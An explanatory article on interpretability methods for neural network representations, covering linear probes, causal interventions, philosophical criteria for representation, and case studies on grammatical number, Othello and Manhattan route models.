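# How researchers state what a trained neural network's internal representations encode

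## Activations, content and the two questions about them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large store of numbers, its weights. Engineers fix the form of the calculation, and training then adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are right or nearly right. Nobody decides what the intermediate steps should mean. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, may translate a sentence well, but its intermediate steps produce only long lists of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers stand for and how the parts of that content fit together.

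How hard this is depends a good deal on the network's task. When a network only reverses short lists of letters, a researcher can write down in advance everything it has to keep track of, but nobody has done this for a network that predicts arbitrary text.

### From input to activations

A neural network first converts its input to numbers. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained many small networks on lists of one to six letters, and the simplest of them illustrates the typical process. During training, the network learns a list of 10 numbers for each letter. It joins the lists for the input letters end to end, with a padding symbol in any empty position, to get 60 numbers. The next stage computes 64 new numbers, each a weighted sum of the 60, and replaces any negative result with zero. Later layers turn these 64 numbers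 into a score for each possible letter at each position in the output.

An activation is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Because the weights stay the same from one input to the next, whatever the network keeps about the current input must be in its activations.

Language models use a design called the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and every token then has its own vector at every layer. In the small letter network, each layer's output replaces the one before. A transformer layer adds its output to what was already there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has the rule in one line:

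$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's calculation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Each layer adds to it in two ways. Attention copies information into a token's vector from the vectors of other tokens (in most language models, only earlier ones). A small network, much like the letter network, processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

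Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing its contents, activations are harder to interpret. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer subtracts it, so an activation from the middle of the model mixes the work of many components. The stream is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons (the individual computing units) as the stream has dimensions. No single entry in the vector has a special status, because rotating the whole space, and the weights that connect to it to match, would leave the outputs unchanged. So researchers mostly look for content in directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers in the vector. In the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues examined, the vectors contain from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers.

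### The carrier and what it carries

The printed word "cat" is a pattern of ink that stands for an animal. Inside a network, an activation is the carrier, like the ink, and whatever it stands for, such as a cat, is its content. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, use "internal state" as a neutral term for whatever a researcher measures inside a system. They treat a representation as an internal state that has content, meaning that it refers to something or stands in for it.

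Researchers often blur carriers and contents, largely because they use the word "feature" for both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes names a piece of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. The distinction matters because carriers and contents raise separate research questions. For example, a researcher studying a language model might ask whether it encodes anything about the person using it, which is a question about content, or whether it does so in one neuron or across thousands of numbers, which is a question about carriers. The researcher can answer either question while knowing little about the other.

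*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted an activation pattern from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. Phi-3's output shifted reproducibly, and by more than in a control condition, towards the region associated with the original input, but the text it generated was about other things. The paper concludes that the experiment moved a carrier but gave no evidence of moving its content. That seems right, since there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same numbers for the same thing.

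Structured content is content whose parts have a definite arrangement. For example, *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* contain the same words but differ in who chases whom. A network that processes such sentences correctly must somehow preserve the arrangement as well as the words.

### Which things, and how

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) separates two questions that studies of activations often treat as one. The first is which concepts a network encodes. The second is how it encodes them, that is, what form the concepts take in the vector and how the vector preserves their arrangement.

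Suppose a model computes a vector after processing *cats chase dogs*. The answer to the which-question might be that the vector encodes two animals, an action and the present tense. The how-question would still be open. Each word could have its own direction, each pairing of a word with a grammatical position could have one, or the vector could combine words and positions by some rule.

Answering both questions at once is difficult, because a failed analysis could mean a wrong guess about either the content or its form. Zhang and McCoy therefore choose inputs for which the encoded content is almost certain in advance. They use sequences of exactly six numbers, and sentences that all follow the pattern "the actor will see the chef". A poor fit then counts against the hypothesis about form. The method only works where researchers already know what content to expect.

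### The linear representation hypothesis

The most common answer to the how-question is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Zhang and McCoy write down, every concept $C_i$ has a vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present:

$$h = \sum_i \mathrm{emb}(C_i)$$

McCoy and colleagues give a toy example with vectors of two numbers. The vector for *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for *jump* is (0.6, 1.8), so the activation for *dogs jump* is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). Other versions multiply each concept's vector by a strength before adding.

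A plain sum ignores word order, so *jump dogs* also comes out as (2.6, 1.5), and *cats chase dogs* gets the same vector as *dogs chase cats*. Treating *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* as unrelated concepts fixes this, but it requires a separate concept for every combination of word and position. The main alternative is role-filler encoding, which gives words and positions separate vectors and combines them by multiplication.

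The hypothesis itself is also somewhat ambiguous. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which networks encode all features as linear directions, from a weak version, on which they encode some features that way. They regard the strong version as refuted. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, and some recurrent networks encode a token's place in a sequence in concentric layers, like an onion. Such counterexamples can't refute the weak version, because it allows for features that aren't linear. Lee and colleagues want researchers who claim linearity to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. The dataset matters because results can differ widely between tests. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on one test of analogies such as *king* is to *queen*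 as *man* is to *woman*, and under 30% on a larger one.

Even the circle may count as linear. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that linearity need not mean one dimension. A circle of weekdays lies in a plane, which is as much a linear object as a line is. They argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that people who disagree about whether it is true are sometimes arguing about different claims.

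### Probes, interventions and variance explained

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen label from activations. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. In the toy case, the weights (1.8, −0.6) make a perfect probe for *dogs*. They give 3.78 for *dogs* alone, 0 for *jump* alone and 3.78 for their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

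Those weights differ from the vector for *dogs*, which is (2.0, −0.3). Yao and colleagues warn that a probe's weights and a concept's vector are different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The toy example illustrates the difference, because adding the probe's weights to an activation would add about 95% of the *dogs* vector and subtract about 17% of the *jump* vector.

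In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If the network encodes *dogs* as (2.0, −0.3), then subtracting that vector and adding the one for *cats* should make the rest of the network behave as if the input had been *cats jump*. A successful probe shows that a label can be recovered from the activation, but Lee and colleagues stress that this doesn't show whether the later layers use it. An intervention can test whether they do. Researchers disagree about how much such use matters for calling a state a representation.

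Variance explained, or $R^2$, measures how closely an approximation $\hat{h}$ matches the real activations $h$, where $\bar{h}$ is their mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

An exact copy has an $R^2$ of 1, and an approximation no better than the mean has an $R^2$ of 0. All variation counts equally towards $R^2$, whether or not it affects the output. Zhang and McCoy therefore also test behaviour by feeding the approximation to the rest of the network in place of the real activation. For small networks that copy or reverse sequences, their approximations averaged an $R^2$ of 0.9385, and the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. The approximations missed about 6% of the variation, which evidently had little effect on these networks' output, but a missing 6% might matter more in another network.

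### A network that reverses lists

McCoy and colleagues explain their method using a small network that reverses lists of letters. Given Q M Z, it outputs Z M Q. The example also shows what a researcher can learn about content from a task. An encoder takes in the letters one at a time and updates a vector of 64 numbers after each. A decoder receives only the final 64 numbers and produces the reversed list and an end-of-list marker from them.

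They trained ten copies of the network, which differed only in their random starting weights, on 50,000 lists and tested them on 5,000 lists that were not in the training set. All ten scored 100%. Memorization cannot account for these scores, because the training set contained only roughly one in 6,400 of the about 321 million possible lists of one to six letters.

Success on that scale constrains the 64 numbers. If the encoder produced the same vector for Q M Z and M Q Z, the decoder would give the same output for both, and at least one would be wrong. The vector must therefore differ between any two lists that the network reverses correctly, so it must contain the identity and position of each letter. We can infer this from the task and the score, without examining the network's internals.

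This leaves open how the vector records each letter's position. It might record Q as the first letter, as the third from the end, or as both. Or it might record each letter's neighbours, with M as the letter between Q and Z. Positions counted from either end are enough to rebuild any list. Neighbours are enough for nearly every list, but A A A B A A and A A B A A A have the same letters with the same neighbours. A perfect score is compatible with counting from either end, so choosing between the two takes evidence from the activations.

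A network may also encode information that the task doesn't require, and its score can't show this either. Some evidence suggests that small networks encode little of this extra information. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put the letters in alphabetical order instead, which doesn't depend on the original order, an approximation that recorded the letters but not their order worked well.

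### The same letters in ordinary text

Reversal is a fixed task because someone can write down the possible inputs, the correct outputs and the relevant variables before looking at any network. Now suppose a language model processes the sentence "She typed Q M Z and the door opened." Its task of predicting what comes next is open-ended because there is no agreed complete list of what matters for the prediction.

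The order of the letters may matter if she has to type them again two pages later, or it may be enough to keep track of the fact that they were a code and that it worked. The model may also need to keep track of who "she" is, what kind of story this is and whether the door was supposed to open. The training text supplies one actual next token, against which the model's prediction is scored. But many other continuations would have been acceptable, and the score doesn't specify which variables the model should track.

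The carrier is also harder to identify in a language model. The reversal network passes everything through 64 numbers, whereas a language model has a vector for each token at each layer, and later tokens can draw on all the earlier ones. McCoy and colleagues therefore had to choose which vector to examine. They gave language models lists of three to five nouns after the words "Here is a list of words:" and chose the vector for the full stop at the end. A decoder that they trained could typically rebuild more than 85% of the lists from that vector, word for word. But the decoder was a separate network with its own fixed task, so its success does not establish that the language model uses the vector in the same way. To check that, they later gave one of the models tasks such as arithmetic and rewriting sentences in the passive, where its own answers could be right or wrong.

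## When an internal state counts as representing something

If a decoder can rebuild a list of words from an activation, the activation carries information about the list. Some researchers would say this is enough for the activation to represent the list. Philosophers usually require more, because carrying information is so common. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but few people would say that a tree represents its age.

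Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into an experiment on a neural network. Activations at some point in the network represent a property of the input if they meet these criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
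- Misrepresentation: the activation for a particular input can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition. She also thinks they come in degrees.

### From criteria to tests

A probe tests for Information. Let $Z$ be the property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and let $h$ be the activation. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

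$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before anyone looks at the activation, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error (its cross-entropy loss) can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, which makes $H(Z)$ one bit. If a probe then has an expected loss of 0.1 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.9 bits about number.

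To test for Use, a researcher changes the activation so that it carries less information about the property, and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding calls this the ablate intervention. Because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the property, her solution is to train several probes that read it in ways the later layers plausibly could, and to require that the change make all of the probes' predictions less certain.

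The change must also preserve the other information in the activation. Suppose BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, is given the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", and a researcher erases the information about number from its activation. If BERT then no longer gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", this suggests that it was using number, unless the change also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, which could produce the same result. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same answers before and after the change.

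The test for Misrepresentation instead checks whether correcting an activation improves the model's output. Suppose that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. Harding calls this shift the correct intervention. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

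### Testing for plural nouns

Grammatical number suits these tests because English verbs agree with their subjects. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", a model has to ignore the plural "keys" and match the verb to "boy".

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that processes one word at a time and updates a memory. They trained probes to predict from the LSTM's activations whether the main verb was singular or plural. Probes on the memory of its upper layer averaged 91% accuracy when the model went on to prefer the correct verb, and 65% when it preferred the wrong one.

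In the sentences that the model got wrong, the probes' accuracy fell below chance after a distracting noun like "keys". Giulianelli and colleagues interpret this as a loss of information. But a probe with no information would score about 50%, so a lower score suggests that the activations encoded the wrong number, as expected in a case of misrepresentation. Giulianelli and colleagues also ran something close to Harding's correct intervention, using the probes to adjust the activations just after the subject, and report a large increase in the model's accuracy.

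The best evidence for Use comes from Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, who worked with BERT. Linear probes removed nearly all uncertainty about the number of both nouns and verbs, at every layer. They then erased this information. If a probe has weights $\theta$, the erased activation is

$$h' = h - \frac{\theta^\top h}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\,\theta$$

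This removes the part of $h$ that lies along the probe's direction. They trained a new probe on the result, removed its direction too, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer recover number.

Erasing number at the subject made BERT worse at choosing the verb, but only when the erased directions were the ones found for nouns. The directions found for verbs also carried number, but removing them from a noun did no harm. BERT apparently keeps separate encodings of "plural" for nouns and verbs, so a claim that it represents number has to specify which encoding. The claim also has to specify the layer, because erasure at the noun hurt only up to layer 8 and erasure at the verb's position hurt only after layer 9, by which point the information had moved from the noun to the verb.

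Harding objects that this method of erasure removes only what linear probes can find, and that it isn't guaranteed to spare other properties. Lasri and colleagues can partly answer the second objection. Removing the verb directions from nouns was harmless, so the procedure doesn't simply break the model. But it could still have damaged something else that BERT encodes along the same directions as noun number. The case that BERT represents number seems strong on Information and Use, but the evidence for Misrepresentation comes from a different network. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of such experiments, calls their support for representational claims about syntax preliminary.

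### Why successful decoding is not enough

Activations usually preserve a great deal about the input, so a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn to compute almost any label from them, including labels the network itself never computes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this risk.

Their example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In the matching control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

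They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could have got most of its score by memorizing words, which accuracy on the real tags alone would not reveal. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

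*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in control tasks are too unlike language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy reflects only the probe. When the researchers replaced the trained model with a randomly initialized one, control accuracy dropped substantially, so it must also depend on the activations. These are good reasons not to treat selectivity as a pure measure of a probe's power, but it still serves as a warning, and researchers continue to adapt control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that could have scored well just by detecting a state's position in the text. To control for this, the researchers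 shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Even a highly selective probe tests only for Information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would have scored 50%.

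Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had been trained separately beforehand. When the same kind of network started with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 61%. McCoy and colleagues' alphabetizing networks apparently kept little of the letter order that their task didn't require, but networks that start with previously trained components can inherit a lot of information that their own task doesn't require.

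It is harder to show that a network doesn't use information when that information might have been useful. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent opener that is still open. Probes could recover the depth, which is the number of brackets currently open (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example). On harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the directions it had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking each closing bracket's attention to its matching opener cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

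Sharma and colleagues intervened on the calculation that determines where attention goes and found that the transformers' depth and distance directions take part in it. So the ablation shows that the transformers can manage without these directions, but not that they ignore them. Harding points out that a network may have back-up mechanisms that hide the effect of an intervention.

Work on larger language models in 2026 found similar gaps between what researchers can decode and what affects the output:

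- Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started from a probe for truthfulness and looked for the features behind the model's behaviour. The features that best matched the probe's direction flipped the behaviour in 6.1% of cases. Features chosen partly by how they activated did so in 17.6%.
- *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could recover a concept's parent category in all four models tested. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions often had only a weak effect on the words it predicted.
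- *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes models whose activations encode which of two things causes the other, although their yes-or-no answers fail to express it.

### What fixes the content

An activation that passes all of Harding's tests for "the subject is plural" may fit other descriptions equally well. In a grammatical present-tense sentence, a plural subject nearly always goes with a verb that lacks a final "s", and Giulianelli and colleagues labelled their activations with the number of the verb. It is therefore unclear whether the activation represents something about the noun or something about the verb to come.

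This problem is familiar from the philosophy of perception. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reviews the main answers and applies them to neural networks. The simplest is causal covariation, according to which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. When someone sees a dog, light reflects off the dog and forms an image on the retina, which leads to a pattern of brain activity. The pattern covaries with the dog, but also with the reflected light and the retinal image, so covariation gives no reason to say that it represents the dog rather than the light or the image.

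The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related problem about error. If a horse in poor light sets off the same brain activity as a dog does, then the activity covaries with both dogs and badly lit horses. On the covariation theory, the activity therefore represents *dog or badly lit horse*, which is accurate when the animal is a badly lit horse. The theory can't explain how a representation could be mistaken, so it can't satisfy the Misrepresentation criterion.

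Teleosemantic theories, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, appeal to function instead. On the classical versions, a state represents what it evolved to indicate or to help the animal respond to. Suppose a brain state evolved because it made animals run from wild dogs. Light and a retinal image helped trigger the state each time, but running helped because a dog was there. The state therefore represents dogs, and if a horse triggers it, it misrepresents the horse as a dog.

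Classical teleosemantics makes a state's content depend on its history. In Donald Davidson's Swampman case, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Swampman would run from a wild dog just as the original person would, but none of his internal states evolved for anything, so on this theory none of them represents anything. Many people find that hard to accept. The covariation theory avoids this result because his brain states would respond to dogs from the start.

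Nicholas Shea, whose theory allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution, accepts part of the conclusion. On his view, Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. This matters for neural networks because they didn't evolve but were trained. The equivalent of Swampman would be a file of random weights that happened to match a trained model's exactly. On Shea's view, the trained model could have content when the accidental copy did not, even though researchers couldn't tell them apart with any probe or intervention.

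A further approach gives weight to what later parts of the system do with a state. If content depended only on current use, Swampman would have it immediately. Use also helps with the dog, because the legs carry the animal away from the dog and not from its own retina. It narrows the possibilities less than one might hope, though. The animal could use the same state in the same way whether it represented *dog* or *dangerous animal*. Likewise, if later layers use a state only to choose the verb, then *plural subject* and *verb without "s"* describe that use equally well. A second use could separate them. If changing the state also changed whether the model later wrote "they" or "it", that would favour the description in terms of the noun. (Another family of theories fixes content by the relations among a system's states, much as a map depends on the distances between its points.)

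Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics and its main rivals explain what a state represents in a system that already represents things, but not how a physical system comes to represent anything. Wu requires that a state can be wrong by the system's own organization, not only according to an observer. In Harding's tests, the researcher chooses the task, and the task determines what counts as an error. Number agreement can meet Harding's standard, but this leaves open whether it meets Wu's.

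### What a training loss settles

The choice of task is central to Shea's theory. He defines a task function as a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilized. Internal states get their content from the information that helps explain how the system performs that function. Baker and colleagues show why the task matters with the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is useful to a rat that is trying to climb out, but not to one that is looking for food along the corridors.

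For the network that reverses lists, the task function is easy to identify because training rewarded only one thing. Harding notes that it is harder to identify for current language models, which go through several stages of training with different objectives. They also pick up tasks from examples in a prompt, and it's unclear whether this counts as the sort of learning that stabilizes a function. Developers and users also select among models by dropping the ones that perform badly. Researchers often want to explain how a model does something that nobody trained it to do.

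Training a language model reduces a number called the loss. When the training text contains "The boy that holds the keys goes", moving probability from "goes" to "go" raises the model's loss. Across billions of sentences, this favours models that get subject-verb agreement right, so it seems fair to call agreement one of a language model's functions. But the loss depends only on the model's outputs, so, as with the list-reversing network, it doesn't determine what the internal states represent.

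The loss also measures success against what people wrote, so if a writer made an agreement error, the model does better by predicting the error. This hardly matters for grammar, because published text is mostly grammatical. But the difference between what is true and what people tend to write could matter a great deal for a state that is supposed to represent whether a statement is true. To call such a state mistaken, a researcher has to pick a narrower task within text prediction, and the loss doesn't determine which one. Landau and Keren go further and ask whether it is coherent to assess a state's content apart from any specific task.

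### Three fields, one word

Some disputes about representation are really about which of these requirements the word carries. Baker and colleagues compared its use in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and sorted the uses into three levels:

| Level | What an internal state needs | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It depends statistically on something | Computer scientists call any hidden layer a representation of the input |
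| Usability | Its information bears on the system's goals, or is in a format that later parts could read | Neuroscientists decode the category of an object from a brain area with a linear probe |
| Actual use | It has a causal role in what the system does | Philosophers distinguish representations from states that merely carry information |

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits different research. Engineers can use the information level to compare hidden layers without arguing about whether the layers really represent anything, but they can't use it to identify errors. For example, someone wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side, even though their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's.

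Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, break the evidence down further. Let $s$ be the feature of interest, $r$ the neural response and $n$ any other features. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)} \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r \mid s)}{H(r \mid s)}$$

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each range from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high when $s$ can be inferred from the response, and specificity is high when the response can be inferred from $s$. Invariance is high when the other features do not affect the response for a given value of $s$.

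Suppose an activation takes four equally common values, one for each combination of a noun's number (singular or plural) and animacy (animate or inanimate). The activation fully determines the noun's number, so its sensitivity to number is 1. Its specificity is only 0.5, because half of its variation reflects animacy, and its invariance to animacy is 0. A probe for number would score 100% without detecting the low specificity or the lack of invariance, since probes mainly measure sensitivity.

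Sensitivity is also the least surprising of the three to find, because information about a feature can't increase along a causal chain. The retina therefore carries at least as much information about what someone is looking at as the visual areas it feeds. Later areas tend to be more specific and more invariant.

Pohl and colleagues add a fourth dimension, functionality, which corresponds to Harding's Use. They hold that showing functionality calls for causal evidence, ideally from an intervention on the response itself. In one experiment, researchers stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, which made subjects more likely to report seeing motion in that direction.

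These measures all depend on which features the researcher thought to include. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents ripeness, using a variety of apple that tends to be red when ripe. A response to redness would look like a response to ripeness unless the researcher varied colour independently of ripeness. For strings of brackets, a researcher can list and check every variable that might be confused with the one being studied, but this isn't possible for arbitrary text.

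## What a fixed task supplies: board games and arithmetic

In board games and arithmetic, as with strings of brackets, a researcher can list everything relevant in advance. A fixed task like these supplies four things:

- A closed list of variables. In a board game, these are the contents of each square and whose turn it is.
- The true value of every variable for every input. A short program can work out the position from the moves so far.
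- A standard for when a network has encoded enough. The position and the player to move determine every legal move, so a network that encodes both needs nothing else to play legally.
- A prediction for every intervention. If a researcher changes one square in the network's activations, the rules determine which moves should become legal.

A fixed task makes it much easier to find out which variables a network encodes. It is less help in finding out how the network encodes them, and researchers have disagreed about that even for very small networks.

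### A network trained only on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated legal Othello games. They took the idea from a 2021 chess study by Shubham Toshniwal and others, whose language model learned to predict legal moves and seemed to keep track of the board, although nobody had looked for the board in its activations. The Othello network received only lists of squares, such as C5 or E3, with no picture of the board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours.

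On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network, so they weren't simply computing the board from traces of the moves. The researchers concluded that the network encoded the board in a nonlinear form.

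For the intervention, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves in the altered position, counting each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked equally well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59). Since those positions can't have appeared in training, this is good evidence that the network computes its moves from an encoding of the board.

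### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs. The accuracy of linear probes rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

A little arithmetic explains the jump. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. With black as 1 and white as −1, a disc's colour is

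$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives their product. So a linear probe for colour will fail even if the activations encode $m$ and $t$ perfectly. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product, which is why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded.

The two sets of labels carry the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is. The task therefore supplied the right variables but allowed two correct ways to label them, and the first researchers chose the one natural to people watching a game. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Relative labels suit the network because the rules treat both players alike, so it can use the same calculation at every move. Some of its attention heads (the parts that copy information between tokens) do alternate, attending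 only to one player's moves.

Their interventions were also simpler. To flip a disc, they added a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without intervention. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors. Later work has confirmed the linear encoding. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports an accuracy of 99.4% or more in the last three layers. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes also work, though somewhat less accurately, in networks trained on several variants of the rules at once.

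How impressive is 99%? Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, which is how well one can predict the label from simple facts about the input, and a ceiling, which is how well one could predict it from the whole input:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Someone who remembers which player placed each disc but ignores all the flips gets 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe did worse, scoring 74% in Garg's test. The "mine"/"yours" probe scored 99% against a floor of 81% and recovered 92% of the available range, so the network must encode the effects of flips. The ceiling in Othello is exactly 100% because the moves determine the board. For probes of language models, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and had to assume 100%.

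From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network does not always need the complete board to find them. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, and a cruder method may sometimes be enough. The board encoding still matters late in the game, when interventions on it reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may well use both methods.

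### Has the network recovered the rules?

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a network encodes the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that encodes nothing about the game and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

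Their solution is to compare longer sequences of moves. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two genuinely different states of a system with finitely many states allow different sequences of future moves, although the difference may take many moves to appear. They base two tests on this. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the continuations it allows differ after histories that lead to different states.

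They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections. Some networks saw only shortest routes, some saw routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some saw random walks. For the last two columns, 1 is a perfect score:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
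|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with noise | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two columns of results suggest that all three networks learned the map, but the last two suggest that the first two networks did not. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes at least 99% of the time.

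A continuation counts as allowed only if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. A network trained only on efficient routes can be expected to give a legal but wasteful turn less than that, which could partly explain the shortest-path networks' low scores on distinction. It doesn't explain why the random-walk network, which was trained on all kinds of legal turns, still failed the compression test for half the states.

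The same issue arises in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li and colleagues' networks. The network trained on random games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both. Experts avoid many legal moves, so predicting their games is a different task from listing legal moves. A researcher who judges the championship network by the rules of Othello is using a standard that only partly comes from its training.

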